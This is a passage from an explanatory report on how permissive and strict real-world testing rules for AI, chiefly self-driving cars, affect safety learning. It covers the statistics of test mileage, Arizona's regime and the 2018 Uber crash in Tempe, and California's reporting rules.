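# Real-world testing rules and what they teach about AI safety

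## What a live test can teach, and who learns from it

Real-world testing means letting an artificial intelligence (AI) system act among the public while its makers are still finding out how it fails. A company might test a driverless car on city streets, a program that renews patients' prescriptions, or a chatbot that millions of people can open on their phones. Governments differ a great deal in how freely they allow this. Under strict rules, a company must get approval before it starts, report to a regulator during the test, or both, and the regulator can stop the test. Under permissive rules, a company can start with little or no approval and has to file few reports.

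Both sides of the argument over testing rules appeal to safety. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, urges other states to copy Arizona's light rules because it expects that fewer obstacles to driverless cars will mean fewer road deaths. San Francisco's county transportation authority complains in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that without public data, city officials cannot objectively assess how the cars affect safety. Both positions depend on safety learning, meaning usable knowledge of how a system fails, how often, and what prevents it. Whether permissive rules produce more of that knowledge than strict ones is an unsettled empirical question.

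*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both their collisions and the miles they drive, and that both figures are available for hardly any other use of AI.

### The vocabulary of automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, at least under set conditions, without a human watching the road. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, explain the scale engineers use to classify driving automation, set by the standards body SAE International. At Level 0, a car only gives warnings or momentary help. At Levels 1 and 2, it helps with steering, speed or both, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and must supervise constantly. A Level 3 system drives itself in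 limited conditions and may ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system does not need that person within its operating conditions, which are the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which it is designed or approved to drive. Outside those conditions, it must reach a safe state, for instance by pulling over, or pass control to a human. A Level 5 system would drive itself in all conditions.

Most commercial services run at Level 4. The best known are robotaxis, which are cars for hire driven by an automated system. During development, a company usually puts a safety driver in the car, who must take over when the system makes a mistake. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a test, whether the system or the safety driver starts it. Exposure is the amount of use, measured here in miles, and analysts divide the number of incidents by it to get a rate. A recall is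 the formal American remedy for a vehicle defect, and it may involve only a software update.

In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicles, while states handle licensing, registration and much of what happens on the road. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, so it doesn't fit this division. States have responded very differently. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a 2023 review, places them on a range from California, which had its own binding rules for testing and deployment, to Delaware and Indiana, which had made none. By April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026).

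### What "permissive" and "strict" run together

The two words cover four separate features of a legal regime, and each affects learning in its own way.

Requiring permission before testing makes a company gather evidence that its system is fit for the road and show it to an official before anyone can get hurt. This takes time and covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. Reporting during the test brings unexpected failures to light. The power to stop a test lets a regulator act on those reports, though a company that fears a suspension also has a reason to report as little as it can. Liability after harm works without a regulator, because a company that pays for its crashes has a motive to learn how to avoid them. But the company can keep what it learns to itself, and outsiders may learn nothing from a private settlement.

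A state can be lenient on one requirement and strict on another. Florida's 2019 law requires neither a human operator nor a license for a fully autonomous vehicle, but it sets $1 million for liability, according to a table of state rules in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025). ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, describes a wider move by state lawmakers to make the carmaker liable when the automated system was driving. A local technology lobbyist told the magazine Governing that Arizona has "a very, very light regulatory regime". But companies that test there have had to report crashes since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal requirement that applies in every state, so the government can still find out about a crash in Phoenix.

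Some scholars would let self-driving cars onto the road easily and then monitor them closely. The 2023 review cites the legal scholar Matthew Wansley, who would increase the flow of safety data and make recall a credible threat for vehicles that create unacceptable risk. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, wants standards for reporting accidents and would have companies certify that they conform to the industry's own safety engineering standards. Neither proposal relies on a regulator to judge the car safe in advance. Such a regime is hard to classify as permissive or strict, which is a good reason to consider the four features separately.

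### Three learners

In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe asks who is learning from self-driving cars, what they are learning and how. At least three groups could learn from a test: the company, the regulator, and everyone else, including rival companies, researchers and the public.

The company running a live test learns the most from it, and learns it soonest. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, describes what happens after a safety driver takes control of a self-driving car. Engineers work out what the car would have done if left alone, and whether it would have crashed. The company can therefore learn from a crash that the driver prevented, while outsiders may never hear about it.

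Outsiders may not hear much about real crashes either. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes, to learn why companies withheld this data even though tools for sharing it already existed. Practical difficulties mattered less than the lack of any incentive to share. The records are expensive to prepare, and they reveal how a company's models and infrastructure work. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage. Sharing the data was political even between teams at the same company. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are across the industry, but they are consistent with the public record, in which companies share little beyond what the law requires.

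The information a regulator receives depends on its reporting form. Sandhaus and colleagues note that official crash reports consist largely of text and general facts. Even the most comprehensive public datasets lack the exact time of a crash, the vehicle's speed at that moment and a detailed record of how the vehicles moved. A regulator may know more than it publishes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reviewed the crash narratives that companies had filed under the federal order. Nearly all of them contained redactions, and some were entirely blacked out.

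The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes, offers a model for sharing lessons with a wider circle. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes its slogan, "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident", in discussing the death of Joshua Brown, a driver whose partly automated car failed to detect a truck. The investigators established that the car had not detected the truck, but they could not establish why from their data. Other companies could therefore learn only part of the lesson, because they knew that such a failure was possible but had little to go on in preventing it.

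States also learn from one another about rules. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), which combines statistical analysis with interviews, finds substantial evidence of this. It also finds that intergovernmental organizations and the private sector help states learn, which means regulators get some of their knowledge about regulating these companies with the companies' help.

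### The case for testing on the public, and the case against

Kalra and Paddock make the basic case for testing on public roads by comparing driverless cars with airbags. An airbag is simple and works in a narrow enough range of conditions that a laboratory can recreate them, but a driverless car meets too great a variety of situations for that. Acharya, Rahman and Mekker (2024), in *State of the Practice of Crash Reporting in the U.S*, make much the same point about simulations and closed tracks, and conclude that driving on real roads is the best way to evaluate safety accurately. Much of the difficulty comes from other people, who break traffic rules, misread the car and step out from behind things. Simulators are poor at revealing behavior like this if their designers didn't include it.

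Object detectors also struggle with unusual objects. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which detectors trained on too few odd cases had an average recall of 12.8%, meaning that they missed most of what they should have found. Engineers can't safely use near-misses to predict accidents either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that the relation between the two probably doesn't hold in rare, difficult cases, which are the ones that matter here. If the cars turn out to drive better than people, waiting will also mean more deaths.

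The objection to live testing is that it puts people at risk without their consent. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who sign a consent form, pedestrians who cross the road in front of a test car haven't agreed to take part, and in 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed one. The objection is stronger because companies keep the data private, so the public bears part of the risk while the company keeps most of the knowledge.

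Public backlash can also end testing. Teoh and colleagues judge that two crashes were enough to lower public confidence and shut down driverless programs: the one that killed the pedestrian in 2018, and one in which a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A closed program produces no new lessons, so a company that tests recklessly can reduce how much everyone learns, including itself. Permission can lapse for political reasons too. New York City's mayor let the robotaxi company Waymo's testing permit expire, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

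The arguments for live testing seem strong, but they show only that driverless cars have to be tested in real traffic at some point. Much of the case for permissive rules also depends on an unstated and unsupported assumption, either that a company should be able to start without permission or that it should be able to keep the results to itself. ASME's *Building a Regulatory Case for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how 19 experts from several disciplines weighed 13 possible harms and eight benefits under four scenarios. They expected regulated driverless cars to do less harm than either unregulated ones or the present situation, and they rated prohibition the least promising option for limiting deaths and injuries. This is informed opinion about the future with no outcome data behind it, but the experts did treat allowing the cars and regulating them as compatible.

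### How many miles it takes

How much a test can teach depends heavily on how rare the failure is. Suppose a car fails at a rate of R per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is very nearly e^(−Rn). Now suppose it has driven n miles with no failures, and its maker wants to claim that the true rate is below R. The claim is reasonable if a car with rate R would have been unlikely to manage so clean a record. For a confidence level C, "unlikely" means a probability of 1 − C. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving gives

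n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American road deaths, which in 2013 ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives roughly 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's project, the forerunner of Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

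That figure is a minimum. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a set limit, requires running the test until about 96 people have died. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

The result also depends on the human benchmark. APM Research Lab gives a more recent national average of about 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles, and 1.73 for Arizona in 2023. With these rates, the requirement falls to about 242 million and 173 million miles. Showing that a car beats the average Arizona driver therefore takes less driving than showing that it beats the average American one, only because Arizona has more road deaths per mile.

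Finding a failure is much easier than ruling one out, provided the failure is common. n is also the distance at which a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars and their rates for human drivers. The software fault in the top row is hypothetical.

| Failure | Assumed rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |
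| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 26 days |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |

A small, brief test on public roads will therefore reveal the common faults, and driving 300,000 miles instead of 30,000 makes little difference to finding them. But a company may encounter a rare and terrible failure only once in several years, and unless someone tells its rivals, they will have to discover it themselves. Reporting rules should be most useful for these failures.

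There are two well-known complaints about the formula. One is that it ignores everything that engineers knew before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a Bayesian method, which begins with a prior degree of confidence in the car and updates it as the miles come in. In its example 69 million miles without a death do the work of 275 million. But the prior confidence has to come from somewhere, and if the company alone holds the evidence for it, nobody outside has much reason to accept the discount. (Once deaths occur, the requirement under this method becomes prohibitive as well.)

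The other complaint is that some miles are easier than others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that a company could accumulate miles on empty roads where nothing challenges the system. The formula also assumes a fixed failure rate, but companies keep changing their software. Strictly speaking, miles driven on the old software don't count toward the new version's record.

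Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that companies could not possibly drive enough miles before releasing the cars to the public. Fleets have since grown, and Governing reports that Waymo has 2,000 vehicles. At the idealized pace above, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company with 2,000 cars in five metropolitan areas has already released them, so the old conclusion still holds in an altered form: evidence about deaths can come only from deployment. A regulator who demands statistical proof of a low death rate before granting permission is in effect refusing it. Granting permission without that proof is an experiment, even if nobody has arranged to collect the results.

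### Why nobody can simply compare the states

The fifty American states apply very different rules to the same technology, but they are a flawed natural experiment because companies choose where to operate. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, takes up the old description of the states as laboratories of policy and notes that companies can settle where the rules suit them, then press other places to follow. Companies may also choose a state for reasons other than its rules. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona* (Abruzzo, 2025), a presentation from that state's transportation department, lists climate, infrastructure and proving grounds alongside the regulatory environment as reasons to choose Arizona. If driverless cars crash less in Phoenix than elsewhere, part of the reason may be the climate rather than the rules.

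A software fix prompted by one state can also reach cars in others. Waymo runs its cars in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Suppose California's regulators forced it to fix a fault, and the fix went out to the whole fleet. Arizona's cars would improve by the same amount, so a comparison of the two states would show no benefit from California's rule even though the rule had worked. Similarly, when a company finds a fault on Arizona's roads, the fix can make its cars in California safer.

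Crash counts are also hard to compare because states record crashes differently. Acharya and colleagues surveyed state transportation officials and found nine states with an established practice for reporting crashes of automated or connected vehicles, and 25 with no standard practice. Definitions and forms also varied. Rules for reporting ordinary crashes differ too. Arizona's police reports cover property damage from $300 upward, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. This may affect comparisons between cities. In Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers, which exclude freeways, Phoenix had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles and San Francisco had 2.40, which makes Phoenix look nearly twice as dangerous. The rates for crashes with injuries were much closer, at 1.33 and 1.27. Part of the gap in police-reported crashes may be real, but much of it could come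 from differences in which minor crashes are reported.

The federal reports avoid the differences between states but have their own problems. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles, which came to 977 incidents once they removed duplicates. They then excluded events that were not crashes, happened off public roads, took place under manual driving or lacked a usable narrative, which left 736. They judged 78% of these too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable. No national rule requires companies to report their miles. Waymo publishes its own, so it was the only company for which Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate, which was 68% below that of human drivers.

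No published study appears to have isolated the causal effect of a testing law on safety. Such a study would need to compare a state that changed its law with a similar state that did not, using the same definition of a crash and known mileage for both states before and after the change. It would also have to account for software updates that reach both states at once. Mallinson and colleagues propose using differences between states to measure the effects of AI policy, but their proposal is a research agenda.

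Abraham and colleagues come closest to a test. They took 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles from a public database that relies on media reports, and looked for changes around 17 events, including new rules and fatal crashes. None had a significant effect on the number of reported incidents. But the same researchers found almost no correlation (0.123) between the media-based series and California's mandatory collision reports, so a law could have halved the number of collisions without changing the number reported in the media.

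## Arizona and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian

By early 2018 Arizona had done more than any other state to welcome tests of unproven self-driving software, according to the trade publication Insurance Journal. Governor Doug Ducey began the policy in August 2015 with an executive order that, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, required state agencies to support testing on public roads. Companies did not have to apply to test. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on the Uber crash, the order's only condition for running an automated system was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, direct the car's movement if necessary.

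Ducey also created an oversight committee, but it did little. It first met in August 2016, a year after the order, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Self-Driving Vehicles Oversight Committee to hold its first meeting* (2016). The newspaper publisher Voice Media Group reported that the committee met once, or perhaps twice.

Uber moved its tests to Arizona after California's Department of Motor Vehicles shut down its San Francisco pilot program in 2016 and insisted that the company register its cars and pay a fee. "California may not want you, but we do," Arizona Governor Doug Ducey said that December. The same month, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed the absence of special permits and licensing among the state's attractions.

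Arizona also required no reports of crashes or disengagements, while California required both and published them. By March 2018, Arizona had more than 600 test vehicles, according to the governor's office, and California had about 365. Insurance Journal attributed the companies' arrival partly to Arizona's rules and partly to the high-tech workforce around Phoenix.

On March 1, 2018, Ducey issued a second order, which covered cars with nobody inside. A company running such cars had to state in writing that they met a few basic requirements, but it could do so up to 60 days after testing began, and the state had no process for checking the statement. For tests with a person in the car, the order added no safety requirement beyond existing law. Uber always had someone in the car, so it filed nothing.

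### The last six seconds

Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. They were Volvo XC90s fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of them was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with a single safety driver aboard. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Streetlights lit the road, and the car was traveling at about the 45 mph speed limit.

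NTSB investigators reconstructed what happened next from the car's logs.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
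| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, which left enough time to stop, but it failed to predict where she was going. The software based each prediction on an object's previous positions and on a typical goal for objects of that kind. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

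Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking toward the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object, either standing still or moving along the adjacent lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the classification stayed the same.

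With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered an emergency. To avoid violent braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, killing her at the scene.

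Removing the one-second delay, perhaps the most shocking part of the design, would probably not have saved her. The system also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the emergency began. Braking from that moment would have reduced the car's speed by about 8 mph. The decisive failure came in the previous four seconds, when the software repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road.

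### The safeguards that were missing

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Both were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the car's brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own equipment active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either missed a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

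The factory braking was off, so the remaining safeguard was the safety driver. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react.

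The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also treated it as a predictable result of the job. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. This driver had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. A test program that relies on a safety driver therefore loses some of its protection as the car improves, unless the company keeps the driver alert.

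Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behavior. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible infraction. Through these reviews, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

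The board traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also handled safety. The NTSB also named two contributing factors outside the company. One was Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. The other was the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

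### Who learned from the crash

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. Tempe police also obtained the safety driver's video-streaming records and measured how far away a driver could have seen a pedestrian. Arizona's testing rules produced no information about the crash, because they required neither a safety plan before the test nor a record of how the system behaved during it. Investigators could establish why the car had failed, unlike in the Joshua Brown case, because Uber gave them detailed logs. The board then published an explanation specific enough for other companies to check their own software for the same fault.

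Uber learned the most from the crash. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It had removed the one-second delay and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. It had worked with Volvo to move its own radars to a different frequency so that the factory braking could stay active. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

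Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, but Pennsylvania had no guidance for such tests at the time of the crash. The state published its first guidance four months later, and officials told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had significantly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 mph now needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The process was formally voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state went through it, and the state asked each of them for more information before granting a permit. Arizona had not changed its requirements by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019.

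### Whether it took a public road

Uber had foreseen that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks, which weakens the argument that only real traffic reveals what other people will do. It used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers for such crossings, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Yet the software had no goal to represent a pedestrian crossing this way. A reviewer could have found both that gap and the rule that discarded an object's history by reading the design. The risk of an inattentive driver was also familiar from decades of research and from Uber's own disciplinary records.

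Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Thatcham knew which scene to stage because the crash that killed Herzberg had already happened. Before the crash, a test engineer would have had to think of a person pushing a bicycle across several lanes at night, and a dummy on a track might not have made the software switch between classifications in the same way. Real traffic is a good source of such oddities, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. But if the driver had been watching, or the factory braking had been on, Uber could have obtained the same logs from a near miss.

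A duty to report crashes would probably not have exposed the danger either. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, across all its test sites, from September 2016 onward. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so a regulator reading the reports would have learned mostly that other drivers rear-end self-driving cars. The phone violations and the decision to remove the second operator were more useful warnings, but crash reports don't cover them. Finding them would have required asking how Uber ran its tests.

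### What changed afterward

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Governor Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona a week later, when the cars were already off the road. In May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the driver. It resumed testing only in Pittsburgh, at first on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Another developer later acquired its self-driving unit.

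The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system, and it asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to review applications before allowing tests. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the first as closed in 2024 and the second as closed in 2020, and shows no closure for the other four.

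Two of those four recommendations went to NHTSA. The board wanted the agency to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, and then to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments mandatory. It replied in March 2020 that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to transparency and safety. Nearly five years later, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national program of evaluation and oversight.

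The remaining two recommendations were that Arizona require every company testing automated vehicles to submit an application, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the applications. Arizona has done neither. In 2021 the legislature put much of Ducey's 2018 order into law, by votes of 59 to 0 and 26 to 1 (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2813*). Under the present statute, a company can still test with a licensed driver aboard without filing anything, as Uber did (Arizona Legislature, *Operation of autonomous vehicles*). To test a car with no driver, it must submit a plan for dealing with the police, along with a written statement covering the car's compliance with federal standards, its ability to reach a safe state after a failure and to obey traffic laws, and its registration and insurance.

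Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Enforcement* (2025), the transportation department may restrict a vehicle for safety reasons if the vehicle "is not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people. That wording would fit the Tempe crash poorly, because the NTSB found nothing mechanically wrong with the Volvo. A court might read the phrase more broadly, since the same section mentions adjustments to the automated driving system as a possible remedy. Before acting, the department must request information, consider the answer, give notice and allow time for a correction. If it suspends a car, it must lift the suspension when the company certifies that it has fixed the problem.

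The Arizona Senate's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026, would add much of what the present law lacks. The state would have to approve a system's operating conditions before the system could drive on public roads, even with a human aboard. Operators of driverless cars would report their miles, collisions and near misses every quarter, and independent auditors would examine performance data at least once a year.

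### The defense of the "Arizona Model"

*Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane* (Norman, 2025) argues for what the Goldwater Institute calls "the Arizona Model". Norman argues that innovation should be allowed by default and that those who want to restrict it in advance should have to show why. He contrasts Arizona with California, where approval to deploy has taken more than two years because several agencies must negotiate. He also prefers a single set of statewide rules to separate city permits. He counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate in Arizona. For safety, he relies on Waymo's figures from more than 20 million miles around Phoenix, which show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

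Much of this holds up. Companies did come, and Waymo chose the Phoenix suburb of Chandler for its planned public robotaxi service. Its safety results there also look good. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a newer study that found the safety gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix.

Norman never mentions Herzberg's death, although he complains that advocates of stricter rules rely on "hypothetical problems rather than empirical evidence". He is objecting to bills that would require a human behind the wheel of commercial vehicles, and the Tempe crash is poor evidence for those bills because the Uber car had a human behind the wheel. The crash is much better evidence against letting companies supervise their own tests. Norman also reassures readers that the state can intervene and demand data when cars perform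 unsafely. But under the enforcement law, the department can request information only if it already has evidence of danger, and Norman describes the reporting requirements as minimal.

Waymo's record alone can't show whether Arizona's rules were adequate, because Uber was testing in the same area under the same rules. Arizona left safety to the companies, and the two handled it differently. A state judging its rules has to consider how well they work when a company is careless, as well as when it is careful.

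The strongest point in Arizona's favor, which Norman does not make, is that California's permit requirement had not kept the same system off the road. At the time of the crash, Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and all its Volvos ran that system. The application that the NTSB recommended would have addressed the problem more directly, because it required a plan for inattentive operators. Uber would have had to explain to a group of experts how one person, alone in the car and rarely checked, would keep watching the road.

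## California's reporting rules and the suspension of Cruise

Uber had a California permit when it tested in San Francisco the same software used in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. But the permit also required companies to report crashes and disengagements, and the state could suspend a company that held one. The disengagement reports turned out to be much less useful than they seemed. In 2023 the state suspended Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), which had failed to mention the worst part of a crash.

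### Three permits and two agencies

The California legislature opened public roads to testing in 2012. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules in 2014 for tests with a safety driver. In April 2018 it added rules for cars with nobody at the wheel. Since then the DMV has had three permits: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without, and one for deployment, which means offering the car to the public. Under the 2018 rules, a company could charge passengers only if it had a deployment permit, and to get one it had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. It did not have to drive any set distance under one permit before applying for the next.

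By June 2026, 36 companies had permission to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, and six could test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy driverless cars.

A company that wants to run robotaxis also needs a permit for paid passenger transport from the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise, for example, had the DMV's permission to drive without a safety driver and the commission's permission to charge for rides. San Francisco had no permit of its own to withhold, so when the county's transportation authority wanted to stop Waymo from expanding commercial service across the city in January 2023, it had to write to the commission. It cited 911 calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for a few minutes to hours.

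Companies with testing permits had to report collisions to the DMV and file a yearly account of their miles and disengagements. The DMV required neither once a company had a deployment permit, so it demanded less information when the company's cars were carrying the public. Companies still sent in crash reports, and a federal order also covered crashes. Buckley and colleagues list separate quarterly reports to the commission.

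The gap in reporting grew as the fleets did. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies with testing permits drove over 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Nearly half of those miles had no driver aboard, according to the Assembly's paper. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, and it did not have to report disengagements for miles driven under its deployment permit.

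### What the disengagement reports contained

Companies had to report a disengagement when the system detected a failure in itself or when safety required the human to take control immediately. Each entry gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who had started the disengagement and a short description of the cause. Disengagements in simulations, on private tracks or in other states did not count. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

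Academics used California's records anyway, because they had little other data. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) points out that universities often lack the facilities to produce their own reliability data. Statisticians have used the records to model how disengagements recur and to plan reliability tests.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a text analysis on all 6,584 reports for 2023. Only 312 descriptions remained after he removed duplicates, because each company wrote from its own templates. Companies used each description for an average of 21 disengagements. Ward sorted the descriptions into eight groups by their vocabulary. More than half of the reports fell into a single group, and 1,926 of those gave an incorrect prediction that had led to a poor plan for the car's movement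 as the cause.

That is broadly the kind of failure that killed Herzberg, so it is useful to know that it was still common five years later. But a company that files thousands of reports under one stock phrase can make its own problem look like the whole industry's. A rival's engineers also learn from the phrase only that predictions fail, not in what scene or why. Ward describes how other researchers tried to rebuild disengagements as virtual test scenarios, but the descriptions were repetitive and often had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

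A single crash could be more instructive. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Pony.ai reported the crash, the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Investigators found that the software could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut itself down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles, and other developers could check their own software for the same bug.

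### Why the counts mislead

Miles driven per disengagement, the obvious statistic to take from the reports, is a poor measure of safety, partly because the company decides what to count. Even the official accounts of the rule differ, so two honest companies could easily have counted differently. According to the Assembly's paper, the definition covered failures and any takeovers needed for safety. When the DMV later explained why it had dropped the reports, it described a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

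Companies could also drive on different roads. Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each test for 100,000 miles. Alder's car makes a dangerous mistake once every 2,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. Birch's car makes such mistakes twice as often in both places. Alder tests mostly downtown and tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which produces four precautionary takeovers for every necessary one, and it reports them all. Birch tests mostly in the suburbs, tells its drivers to wait, and reports only the takeovers that prevented something dangerous.

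| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown miles | 80,000 | 10,000 |
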